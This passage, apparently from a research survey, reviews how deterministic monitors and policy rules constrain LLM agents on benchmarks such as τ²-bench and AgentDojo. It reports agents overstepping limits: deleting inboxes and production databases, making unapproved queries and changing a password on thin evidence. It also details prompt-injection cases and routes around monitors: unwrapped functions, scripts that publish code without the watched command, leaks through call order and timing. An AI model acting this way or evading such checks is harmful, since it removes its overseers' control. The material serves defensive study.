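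Kang and colleagues also simulated customers who lied about being eligible for flight changes. These customers obtained a forbidden change in 20.0% of attempts without PolicyGuide and 8.7% with it. PolicyGuide accepts claims about eligibility only when a tool result confirms them. For steps that must never be skipped, such as the customer's acceptance before a payment, a company would need a stricter version that blocks the call whenever the step is missing. Kang and colleagues leave that version as a future extension.

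## Writing the rules and finding mistakes in them

Palumbo and colleagues point out that FORGE's guarantee covers only the policy as written, so enforcement can't recover a condition that the policy's writer left out. Most companies write their policies in ordinary English, so a person or a language model first has to translate them into rules.

### One sentence, two translations

In the airline part of τ²-bench, simulated customers ask an agent to book, change or cancel flights, and a policy document tells the agent what the airline permits. One sentence is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". Another passage lets a customer with a basic economy booking move to a different cabin if the flights stay the same. In simplified form, FORGE's rule is:

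```
Deny(x) :- Updates(x, b), BasicEconomy(b), ChangesFlights(x, b).
```

The rule denies call x if x updates booking b, b is in basic economy, and x would change the flights. The last condition matters because the agent uses the same tool to change flights and cabins.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to turn policy documents into rules. It turned the same sentence into a rule with only the first two conditions, so the rule also blocks the cabin changes that the airline permits. Yu and colleagues examined a sample of 15 calls that this rule refused, all of which would have changed only the cabin, and found that at least four of the refusals were wrong. A language model acting as judge rejected the other 11 calls for reasons that the rule doesn't test, such as how the agent had presented the price.

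Palumbo and colleagues check a translated policy for coverage, meaning that at least one rule represents each relevant requirement, and for faithfulness, meaning that the text justifies each rule. NOMOS's rule passes the coverage check because the sentence about basic economy has a rule, but it fails the faithfulness check because the document doesn't justify refusing a cabin change.

A rule that is too weak can pass both checks. FORGE's airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even one about a different booking. It passes because the requirement has a rule and the text justifies everything the rule blocks. To find this weakness, a reviewer would also have to check whether the rule blocks everything the text forbids.

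Sometimes the policy text itself is unclear. If an agent announces two changes and the customer says yes once, the airline's document doesn't specify whether that confirms both. Yu and colleagues found that an agent with no monitor broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each one needed its own confirmation, and in 36.8% if one confirmation could cover several. The company has to choose a reading before anyone can translate the requirement correctly.

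### Customer service with and without FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail documents into several dozen rules each and tested them with three models. Each model attempted each of the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with FORGE and four times without. The agents had the written policy in both conditions, so the test measured the effect of adding enforcement to written instructions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

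| Model | Airline, instructions only | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, instructions only | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Most of the improvement was in the airline tasks. The share of these tasks that a model completed on all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3% on average. GPT-5.2 gained the most, and Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE in both settings.

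FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline attempts, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. The blocked calls included 42 attempts to cancel bookings that weren't eligible and 22 attempts to add bags the customer hadn't requested. Palumbo and colleagues also split the 150 combinations of model and airline task by whether FORGE had blocked any calls. In the 33 where it had, the success rate was 38.6% without FORGE and 69.7% with it. In the other 117, the success rate was 84.8% with or without it. This suggests that the gain came from the blocks, which gave the agent a chance to correct mistakes before they changed a booking.

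The success rates don't measure how well the agents followed the policy, because τ²-bench mainly scores the final state of the company's database. Without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity in 17 retail attempts, and 13 of those received full marks. Both documents require the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but none of FORGE's rules enforced this. With FORGE, 34.0% of the airline turns that contained tool calls had more than one, compared with 34.5% without it. A coverage check would show that this requirement had no rule.

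### Defects that leave a rule looking correct

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) measured how often a language model makes mistakes when translating English statements about who may do what into Rego, a widely used policy language. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the 372 statements produced a policy that passed all their automatic checks. This rose to 50.3% with a longer process that first separates each statement into parts, such as the person, the action and any condition, then checks the code and asks the model to correct errors.

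Most of the single prompt's failures were easy to notice, because the model returned a policy for only 77 of the 372 statements. On those 77, which the longer process also translated, the success rates were much closer, at 74.0% and 90.9%. Some of the remaining defects were harder to see:

| What the policy needed | Present with a single prompt | Present with the longer process |
|---|---|---|
| An active rule for a prohibition | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
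| A condition limiting access to the owner | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A condition on status, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

In the first kind of defect, the model set the default to refuse but wrote no rule that denied the forbidden action. The default blocks the action only until someone adds a broader permission that includes it, because there is no denial to override that permission. In the second kind, the model turned a statement that patients may view their own records into a rule that lets any patient view any record. Policies with either defect can compile without errors. The counts are too small to give reliable rates, but they show that these defects occur even in short, single-sentence policies.

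The figures for fully correct policies should also be read with caution. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy count a policy as correct if it compiles, passes a check for poor coding style, allows a request it should allow, and refuses one it should refuse. The system generates those test requests from its own interpretation of the statement. If that interpretation is wrong, the policy and the tests may share the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't establish that a policy means the same as the original text.

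Generated rules can also miss dangers. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the agent must ask the user. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for agents that control robots, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules flagged only 70.96% of the hazards. In driving tests, o1's rules kept the vehicle from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. The researchers' own rules prevented all the hazardous robot actions and driving violations in their tests.

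### Checks when the rules are loaded

NOMOS uses a 26-billion-parameter model to translate each clause five times, with conditions chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code then checks every candidate rule against the names of the available tools and their arguments. The next table shows the structural defects this check found.

| Defect | Airline, of 79 candidates | Retail, of 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|
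| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the setting can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool without a valid reason | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

These are percentages of candidate rules, many of which were repeated translations of the same clause. After the checks, NOMOS merged the duplicates and discarded rules that appeared in only a minority of the five translations. This left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

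The first defect would have made every retail conversation fail. The document requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two.

A rule that tests a missing argument blocks every call if the condition must hold for a call to run, and may block none if the rule forbids calls that meet the condition. Yu and colleagues found the second problem when they compiled rules for AgentDojo's Slack tasks. One rule tested an argument called `recipient`, which some of the tools it covered didn't have, and 15 of 105 attacks led to a harmful call that ran. NOMOS replaced the condition with a broader one that also covered other names for a destination, and no attack succeeded. But the share of tasks completed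 when there was no attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The new rule is also stricter than the model's version because it lacks the exception for recipients in the transaction history.

To test the checks, Yu and colleagues collected a new set of candidate rules and compiled them with and without verification. Without verification, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. With verification, NOMOS produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could work. A more capable commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 airline candidates read an argument that the tool lacked. Another would have blocked all 14 tools because it required authentication, which the airline setting has no tool for.

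NOMOS caught that last rule when it loaded the finished file. It repeats most of its checks at this point, so they also apply to rules written or edited by hand. The checks take milliseconds and don't use a language model. However, the test for rules that block their own remedy examines one rule at a time, so NOMOS will load two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

These checks also can't establish that a rule matches the document's meaning. The faulty basic economy rule passed because its condition was on the list, and the tool existed and accepted a booking number.

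### Replaying recorded runs

Replaying recorded runs can reveal some rules that work mechanically but block the wrong calls. NOMOS takes runs in which an agent without a monitor completed its task and calculates which calls the new rules would have refused.

This exposed a serious mistake in a set of telecom rules. Under the company's policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed all the structural checks, but in the replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The model had also applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, but there it blocked none of 44 calls, so NOMOS flagged the rule only for payment requests.

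NOMOS flags a rule for a tool when the rule blocks at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs. No airline or retail rule reached this threshold, not even the faulty one about basic economy. A lower threshold would catch more mistakes but also flag useful rules, because an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy. For example, many of the blocked calls made a second change on a single confirmation.

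The replay is also of little use for finding rules that are too weak. A rule that can never block anything gets the same result as one that blocks only harmful calls, because neither refuses a legitimate call. The replay also can't test a rule on calls that the recordings don't contain. For example, one airline rule covered a tool for sending compensation certificates, but the agent never used that tool in a successful run, so the replay provided no evidence about the rule.

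Comparing the generated rules with hand-written ones didn't reveal the basic economy mistake either, because the hand-written rules contained it too. Yu and colleagues found it by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full document and the conversation leading up to each refusal, then checking its judgments against the records. The checking was necessary, since in a separate audit the model had the facts wrong in 30 of the 77 cases where it disagreed with the hand-written rules.

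### Searching for a counterexample

A recording contains only what happened in one run, while a solver can consider every case that a policy's terms can describe. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use this approach on rules that a language model proposes from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that earlier versions failed to stop. ActGov describes each tool call in a record with a fixed set of fields, and each field has a limited number of possible values. Before deployment, the Z3 solver looks for a record r and verdict v that satisfy this formula:

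∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Domain(r) means r is a possible record, P(r, v) means the policy gives r the verdict v, and ¬A(r, v) means this verdict violates a safety assertion, a general statement that must hold whatever the individual rules are.

Suppose the record has three fields: whether the call is an email or a web request, whether its destination came from the user or from untrusted text, and whether the user approved it. There are eight possible records. The assertion is that no call may go to a destination from untrusted text without approval. A draft policy denies such emails and allows everything else. The solver would return this counterexample:

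| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | Web request |
| Destination | From untrusted text |
| User's approval | No |
| Verdict | Allow |

The author can then extend the denial to web requests and run the solver again. If the solver finds no counterexample, the policy satisfies the assertion for all eight records. ActGov deploys a policy only when it satisfies every assertion, and an administrator also reviews the rules.

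The proof applies to the records, but a language model fills in some of their fields while the agent is running. If the model records an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the monitor can allow the call even though the proof is sound. The solver also can't check whether a policy is useful, since a policy that blocks every call would satisfy the assertion in the example.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. No attack succeeded on their AgentDojo test cases, whereas 3.1% to 6.9% succeeded without a defence. When there was no attack, task completion fell by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are for the whole system, including the administrator's review, so they don't measure what the solver contributed. The policies didn't transfer well. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer workflows, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60.0% of tasks under a policy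 developed for AgentDyn and 10.0% under the one developed for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo policy, but it blocked most of the work.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Each of these methods compares the rules with something that already exists: the company's document for coverage and faithfulness, the list of tools for load-time checks, past runs for a replay, and the assertions for the solver. If the airline's managers never considered whether an agent may give one passenger's travel dates to another, the document may not mention it, and rules that allow the disclosure could pass every check.

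Even a requirement stated in the document can be missing from both the rules and the checker used to test them. Yu and colleagues measured violations in retail with a checker whose rules they had written separately from NOMOS's. It initially found violations in 3.3% of the changes that agents made under NOMOS, but an audit showed that it missed refunds to the wrong payment card and exchanges of an item for itself. NOMOS's own rules didn't cover these mistakes either. After the researchers added rules for both to the checker, the rate for the same recordings rose to 6.9%, or 40 of 582 changes, and the two mistakes accounted for 21 of those 40 violations. This was still much lower than the 30.8% without NOMOS.

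*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) includes a small test of how much a missing rule matters. The paper's system decides whether an agent may use a tool in a particular task. The researchers implemented its policy as logical rules, as conventional code with risk scores, and as instructions to a language model. With the full policy, all three versions gave the right answer in all 20 scenarios. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about tools whose effects didn't match the task and about dangerous combinations of calls, such as reading a sensitive file and then contacting an outside service.

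Testing can reveal a missing requirement. When an attack gets past ActGov during development, the language model can use the record of that failure to propose a new rule. Someone still has to recognise the result as a failure, which is harder when the harm is a disclosure that no policy mentions.

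## Making sure every action reaches the check

A correct rule can't stop a call that never reaches the monitor, and it can give the wrong verdict if the facts it tests are wrong. Palumbo and colleagues therefore guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy only if two conditions hold:

- **Complete mediation:** the monitor intercepts every action the policy covers before that action has any outside effect.
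- **Faithful observation:** the recorded facts accurately describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities that the policy uses.

FORGE tries to meet both conditions by wrapping functions in the agent's program. It wraps the functions that run tools in agent frameworks such as LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, and the functions that send web requests in two Python libraries. Wrapping the web request functions matters because a tool's code may contact a website while it runs, and a monitor that checked only the tool call would miss that request.

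The guarantee doesn't cover functions that nobody has wrapped. Palumbo and colleagues give the examples of code that opens a raw network connection or writes directly to an input or output stream. In their AgentDojo tests, FORGE checked tool calls but not the agent's final answer to the user. When the policy that checks where destinations came from was combined with a defence that repeats the user's request, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded without a blocked call, all involving the final answer.

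The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. The guarantee doesn't cover any policy that lets the agent change the rules or the running program, since the agent could then remove the check.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

FORGE handles each intercepted action in five steps:

1. It identifies the message that led to the action.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received everything in the action's backward slice.
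3. It collects facts about the action and its arguments, the verified identity behind it, and the events it depends on.
4. The policy engine applies the Datalog rules to these facts.
5. FORGE blocks or releases the action according to the deny-overrides order.

The first step is simple when a framework creates an object for each tool call, because FORGE can attach the message's identifier to that object. A web request from inside a tool's code has no such object, so FORGE keeps the identifier in a variable tied to the running task, and the wrapper around the web library reads it from there.

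The wait is necessary because the policy engine has several workers, each with its own copy of the event graph, and updates take time to reach them. Suppose an agent reads a secret file, which FORGE records as update 57, and then proposes an email in a message recorded as update 58. The request for a verdict carries the number 58. A worker that has received only the first 56 updates has no record of the agent reading the file and might allow the email. It therefore waits for the other two updates before applying the rules, so a slow update can delay the verdict without changing it.

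FORGE depended on both conditions to prevent unapproved queries in the drug-safety system MALADE. Without FORGE, every trial included at least one such query. The policy requires that the query have an approval from the same session, that it come from the agent responsible for using the drug-label database, and that the user behind it have permission to access the data.

The rule checks the request's web address instead of the tool's name, so it applies to any tool that contacts the database through a wrapped library. It also requires the approval to appear in a tool result, so an agent can't satisfy it just by claiming to have approval.

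A separate rule lets the surrounding program look up drug codes when no agent's message led to the request. If FORGE lost the link between a message and a request, it could treat an agent's look-up as the program's own and wrongly apply this exception.

The agents in this test skipped a required step, but they weren't trying to avoid the monitor. The result shows that FORGE can enforce the approval on the routes it covers, but not how well it would contain an agent that found another route.

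### In the framework, at a gateway or in the database

Because FORGE's wrappers run inside the agent's program, they can record the conversation and results that led to each call. But developers have to add wrappers for every new framework or library. A gateway is a separate service that receives tool calls from many agents and passes on those that its rules allow.

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a gateway called AgentCore Gateway. Netskope's *Governing Agentic AI at the Decision Point* reports that the gateway's policy engine became generally available in March 2026, with rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source language. In May, Verma and Katkade (2026) described Google's Agent Gateway, which lets companies add their own checks to traffic between users, agents and tools.

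HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains the benefit of putting checks at a gateway. If the checks are scattered through an agent's code, a security team has to read that code to see whether any are missing. A gateway keeps the rules in one place where the team can read them, and the rules still apply if the agent's code has a bug.

A gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. Sood points out in *5 AWS AI Controls Every Security Team Should Have* that blocking access to a tool server doesn't constrain an agent that can run AWS's command-line program directly. AWS advises designers to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials permit.

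One remedy is to keep credentials away from the agent. AgentCore Gateway can add them to the requests it passes on, and FORGE can do the same for web requests. A request that bypasses the monitor then reaches the service without valid credentials and fails. This doesn't work if the agent can find another copy of the credentials, for example in a configuration file.

A check can also run in the system that holds the data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) presents FlowGuard, which rewrites database queries so that the database applies a policy while computing the answer. Suppose a member of the public asks an agent for average income by district, and the records for one district cover only two people. A gateway that checks only the text of the query can't detect the problem, because the text doesn't include the number of people behind each average. FlowGuard adds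 a count to the query, and the database leaves out any average based on fewer than three people.

Another FlowGuard policy lets a user's status change to "Verified" only from "Created". A third withholds any result derived from a record that isn't marked as sanitised. This can keep planted instructions from reaching the agent, but only if the procedure that marks records as sanitised catches them.

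FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries in a standard set of database queries. In this test, Summers and colleagues used one simple policy and no agents, so the result gives little evidence of how well the design would protect a working system. They also leave open how to handle a series of queries that are harmless separately but not together, and how to handle tools outside the database.

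| Where the check runs | What it can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Tool calls and the earlier events behind them | Actions through functions that nobody has wrapped |
| Gateway | Tool calls and their arguments, from every connected agent | Requests that reach a service by another route |
| Database | The records behind an answer or update | Actions elsewhere, and flows across several queries |

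A gateway that receives only the tool call can limit a payment to $500, but it can't apply a rule about what the agent read earlier unless the agent's program also sends that history. The database has the most detail about its own records but doesn't have the user's request. A company with rules about both may therefore need checks in more than one place.

### Narrow tools and tools that run code

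Even when the monitor intercepts a call, it may be unable to determine what the call will do. A payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount has one effect, and a rule can limit both arguments. But a tool that runs code takes a program as its argument. That program might calculate a total, delete files or send a payment, and no method can determine in advance what every possible program will do.

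Palumbo and colleagues faced this problem with the coding agent that must scan its changes before publishing them. The agent runs commands through a general terminal tool, so FORGE detects an attempt to publish by the words `git push` in the command. In one demonstration, the agent wrote a search feature with a serious security flaw and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the command because no scan had covered the change. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw. It fixed the flaw, passed the scans and published the code.

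The rule works only if every command that publishes code contains those words. But a command that runs a saved script can publish code without containing them. The monitor would still intercept that command, but it would have no record that the command publishes anything, so faithful observation would fail. A separate publishing tool would be easier to check, as long as the terminal had no publishing credentials.

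Another approach is to limit what the code can affect. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) demonstrates this with a customer-service agent that writes Python code to calculate refunds. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no network access, 64 megabytes of memory and a five-second time limit. It can return a number, and the agent records the refund in a separate database update, where a rule can check the amount.

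The sandbox doesn't ensure that the calculation is correct, so the later check still matters. Cutting off the network suits a refund calculation better than a task such as publishing software, which requires outside access.

### Searching the code for unguarded operations

To achieve complete mediation, developers have to find every place where an agent's program can affect something outside it. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can help. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, a program that searches code for a predefined list of operations, such as running commands, deleting files and contacting websites. It then traces the code backwards from each operation to find out whether the agent's input may reach it, and looks for signs of a guard.

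Cui illustrates the method with three tools that run the same kind of command. The first passes the agent's input straight to the command. The second replaces the input with a fixed value, so the agent can't influence the command. The third checks the input against an allow-list. A search for the command alone would treat all three alike.

AgentSecGraph examined 67 collections of agent code in 51 minutes on a laptop and found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that outside input might reach 41.15% of them, and signs of a guard on 12.88% of them. The share with signs of a guard ranged from 51.29% for file deletion to 1.37% for calls to external tools.

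The other 87% of operations aren't necessarily vulnerable, because the analysis mostly follows code locally and may miss a monitor in another part of the program. Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours and confirmed only one as a vulnerability. One more was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or restrictions that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. Signs of a guard also don't prove that the guard works.

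Developers could compare the operations in such a list with the functions their monitor wraps, and investigate any operation that no wrapper covers. AgentSecGraph doesn't make this comparison itself, can't find effects missing from its predefined list, and may overlook tools that a program adds while running.

### What current guidance recommends

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's response to a January 2026 request for information from CAISI. It recommends deterministic controls outside the agent that form a "security box" through which all the agent's interactions with the outside world must pass. It also says that agents shouldn't be able to alter the records used to monitor them, which is one requirement for faithful observation.

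AWS recommends that people initially make the final decision on high-consequence actions. A company can then relax this requirement for one type of operation at a time, if it finds from its records that the agent's recommendations have been sound. Some limits should probably stay in place however well the agent performs.

AWS staff and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give more specific advice in a 2026 eBook chapter. They recommend that no single component should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, according to the summary in AWS's *Agentic security*. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, the chapter's most important recommendation is to refuse any tool call that the rules don't explicitly permit. High-impact actions should go to a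 person even when the system's confidence is high. When an agent retrieves data, the system should apply the user's permissions, so that records the user isn't allowed to see never reach the model.

This advice fits the research on complete mediation, but AWS's principles don't include measurements of how many attacks the controls stop or how much work they block. AWS also sells products that implement them, and the SANS Institute lists AWS, Google and Microsoft as sponsors of sessions at the accompanying event.

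Google's refund demonstration shows that whether a check stops a bad action depends on the rule it enforces. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. In Saboo and Dong's design, each agent signs its database updates with its own key, and the database rejects any update without a valid signature. The signature identifies the agent that made the update and reveals later tampering, but a tricked agent can still sign a $10,000 refund.

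A gateway is meant to stop that refund. Its sample rule blocks any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the text "149.00". This stops the $10,000 refund, but it would allow a refund of 10149.00, which contains the same characters. It would also block a correct refund of $120, even though the agent's normal job includes subtracting restocking charges. A working version would need to read the amount from the update and compare it with the refund due on that order.

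## Attacks that satisfy the rules

Even if the monitor checks every tool call and applies every rule correctly, an attacker may be able to do harm with calls the rules permit. For example, if a policy lets an agent email a summary to a colleague, the attacker may only need to make the summary false.

### Testing a policy against a hijacked agent

To test Sapien's policies separately from the model's own resistance to injection, Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the agent. If L is the set of call sequences the policy permits and G is the set that achieves the attacker's goal, the policy blocks the attack only when the two sets have no sequence in common:

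L ∩ G = ∅

Nobody could try every sequence, so the researchers use three automated checks and judge the remaining cases by hand:

1. If the policy never permits a tool that the attack requires, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the sequence of calls that AgentDojo supplies as a solution to the attacker's goal, the attack succeeds.
3. An adversarial agent receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence that achieves it. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.

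The test treats a language model's output as trustworthy only when the model writes the initial policy, or when it later fills in a missing part of the policy using data the attacker hasn't touched. If a rule depends on a model's assessment of an email, the test treats the model as if the attacker had fooled it into approving the email.

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a policy in which a model lists the allowed tools for each task. They ran the comparison on AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications such as GitHub and Notion. The table shows the share of attacks each kind of policy blocked.

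| Test | Models | Tool allow-list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks | Four models | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

The allow-list did well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. If the user only wants to know how much they spent last month, the list can leave out the payment tool, which is enough to prevent a theft.

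Toolathlon doesn't include attacks, so the researchers wrote one or two for each task, aimed at the tools and data the task already uses. In one task, the agent plans a walking route across a campus and saves it to a file, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent compiles interview feedback, and the attacker wants to change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire". Both tasks require writing a file, so an allow-list has to permit the tool the attacker needs. Sapien can also restrict which file the agent writes and, in some cases, what it writes there.

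Toolathlon's attacks were also harder to separate from the agent's work, so its lower figures don't show that long tasks are harder to protect. They do suggest that AgentDojo's figures overstate how well policies protect against an attacker who knows what the agent normally does and chooses a goal to match. The 40-attack test is too small to rank the models that wrote the policies. Block rates ranged from 62.5% to 85.0%, or from 25 attacks to 34.

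### Why the remaining attacks got through

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien's policies permitted by cause:

| Cause | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The harm depended on the meaning of text | 82.1% | 84% |
| The rule was looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left reading unrestricted | 16.1% | None |

Most of the attacks in the top row worked through something the agent wrote, such as a file, a message or its final answer. One AgentDojo goal, which is only to make the agent output a particular sentence, accounted for 36% of successful attacks on that benchmark. No rule about tool calls can stop this attack, because the agent's answer to the user isn't a tool call.

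The top row also includes tasks where the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document that the attacker can edit, which lets the attacker's text shape the policy. Some attacks in this row might fail in practice because a model checking the text could detect them. The test can't measure how many, since it assumes that every such check misses the attack.

The loose rules were avoidable mistakes. On Toolathlon, a rule often named the right folder or GitHub repository but not the exact file, so the attacker could change other files there. One AgentDojo policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. Another got an argument's name wrong, which left the real argument unrestricted. Comparing the policy with the tool's documentation, as NOMOS's checks for missing arguments do, would have revealed that mistake.

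Sapien often places no restrictions on tools that only read information, because the agent may need to look in places the user didn't mention. But one AgentDojo attack succeeds as soon as the agent visits a web address the attacker chose. Limiting which pages the agent may visit would block this attack, but could stop tasks that require browsing pages nobody listed beforehand.

### A false message to a permitted colleague

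Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's public web page and email the summary to Ben, a colleague with an example.com address. Somebody has tampered with the page, so the summary gives the wrong delivery date. The next table compares how four rules would treat this email and an accurate one.

| Rule | Accurate summary | False summary |
|---|---|---|
| Send only to example.com addresses | Allow | Allow |
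| Send only to people who may read the data | Allow | Allow |
| Send only to an address from a trusted source | Allow | Allow |
| Send only text from trusted sources | Block | Block |

The domain rule checks only where the email is going, so it allows the email to Ben whether or not the delivery date is right. The next two rules also allow both the accurate summary and the false one, because Ben may read a public page and the user supplied his address. The last rule blocks the false summary, but it also blocks the accurate one because both come from an untrusted page.

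These rules can't distinguish the two emails because the tool, the recipient and the source of the text are the same in both. The monitor would need another fact, such as a delivery date from the company's own order records, or somebody would have to judge whether the summary matches a reliable source.

A false summary of this kind wouldn't count as a successful attack in the FIDES tests, because Costa and colleagues excluded both attacks that only changed text and actions that the policies permitted. These actions included sending a Slack message that contained no web address and went only to people allowed to read it. For the basic agent with policy checks on, AgentDojo's own scoring recorded 11 successful attacks in travel and seven in Slack, and the researchers excluded all 18. That is reasonable in a test of whether the policies work as written, but someone who acts on a false message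 may still be harmed.

### What an observer can learn from permitted calls

Labels can stop explicit flows, in which secret data passes directly into something an outsider can read, but they can miss implicit flows, in which the secret affects a decision and an outsider can learn something about it from the result.

Suppose an agent has prepared two public announcements, one cheerful and one cautious, and stored them in variables. It then reads a confidential sales forecast and publishes the cheerful announcement. The text contains nothing from the forecast, so it is still labeled public, and a rule that checks only that label allows the call. But anyone who knows how the agent chooses can infer that the forecast was good.

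The property that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES, explicit secrecy, permits this. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect on that data of the steps the agent took. With ≈ meaning "has the same public contents", explicit secrecy requires:

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The condition holds because publishing the cheerful announcement gives the public the same text whichever forecast is in the data. But if the forecast had been bad, the agent would have taken different steps and published the other announcement, so its choice reveals whether the forecast was bad. The condition doesn't detect this leak because it doesn't compare one set of steps with another.

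FORGE's rule about tainted secrets could block the announcement, because it checks everything the agent read before proposing the call, not only the text's label. But the rule has no call to check when the agent reveals a secret by doing nothing. For example, if the agent publishes an announcement only when the forecast is good, readers who know this can infer a bad forecast when no announcement appears.

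Costa and colleagues point out that the designers of web browsers and of TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, accept the same limit. An agent that hasn't been hijacked reveals only a little through each decision, but a hijacked agent, which Sapien is meant to contain, could leak information this way deliberately and repeatedly. If a policy allows six different calls in any order, there are 720 possible sequences, so the order alone can reveal up to log₂ 720, or about 9.5, bits to anyone who can observe it.

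The timing of an agent's calls and the length of its network packets can also carry information. Costa's group leaves both out of its formal model, and Tiffany's group doesn't intend Sapien to prevent leaks through timing or the order of permitted calls. Checking the contents of each call doesn't hide these traces, so a company that needs to hide them would have to limit what outsiders can observe.

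### Harm without an attacker

Tiffany and colleagues note that agents have emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. Rules about untrusted data offer little protection against such mistakes when the conversation contains only trusted text.

In one banking task from the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change the account's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of each transaction in a variable because an attacker could have written it, but it showed the agent the amounts and dates. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. Because it had not read the description, the conversation was still trusted and the policy allowed the change.

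AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and Costa and colleagues point out that the agent broke no policy. But the agent could have used the same reasoning to change the password after an ordinary rent payment. The trusted label meant that no outsider's text had influenced the decision, but the agent could still have made it on too little evidence.

A policy written for the task can stop some of these mistakes. If the user asks only for a summary of their inbox, Sapien can block any call that deletes an email, whether the agent proposes it by mistake or because of an attack. This protection weakens as the request gets vaguer. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker using that name. With a request to "handle my inbox", the policy can rule out even fewer actions.

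Sapien also treats the user's request as correct, so if the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy permits the deletion. And because Sapien can't make an agent continue, an attacker can still persuade the agent to stop working.

### How far a few rules about origin can reach

An argument for simple rules is that many attacks look different but need the same kind of call. Yu and colleagues found that three conditions covered AgentDojo's nine banking attacks:

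| What the rule tests | Attacks covered |
|---|---|
| Did the user name the recipient, or is the recipient in the account's transaction history? | 7 |
| Did the user supply the new password? | 1 |
| Did the user ask for a change? | 1 |

If the harmful calls in two attacks must meet the same set of tested conditions, a rule that blocks one attack on the basis of those conditions also blocks the other. The number of rules a company needs therefore depends on how many different sets of conditions there are, not on how many ways an attacker can phrase an instruction. For example, a rule that blocks transfers to unknown recipients still works if the attacker splits a theft into several payments to an unknown recipient, or hides private data in the description of a $0 transfer to one.

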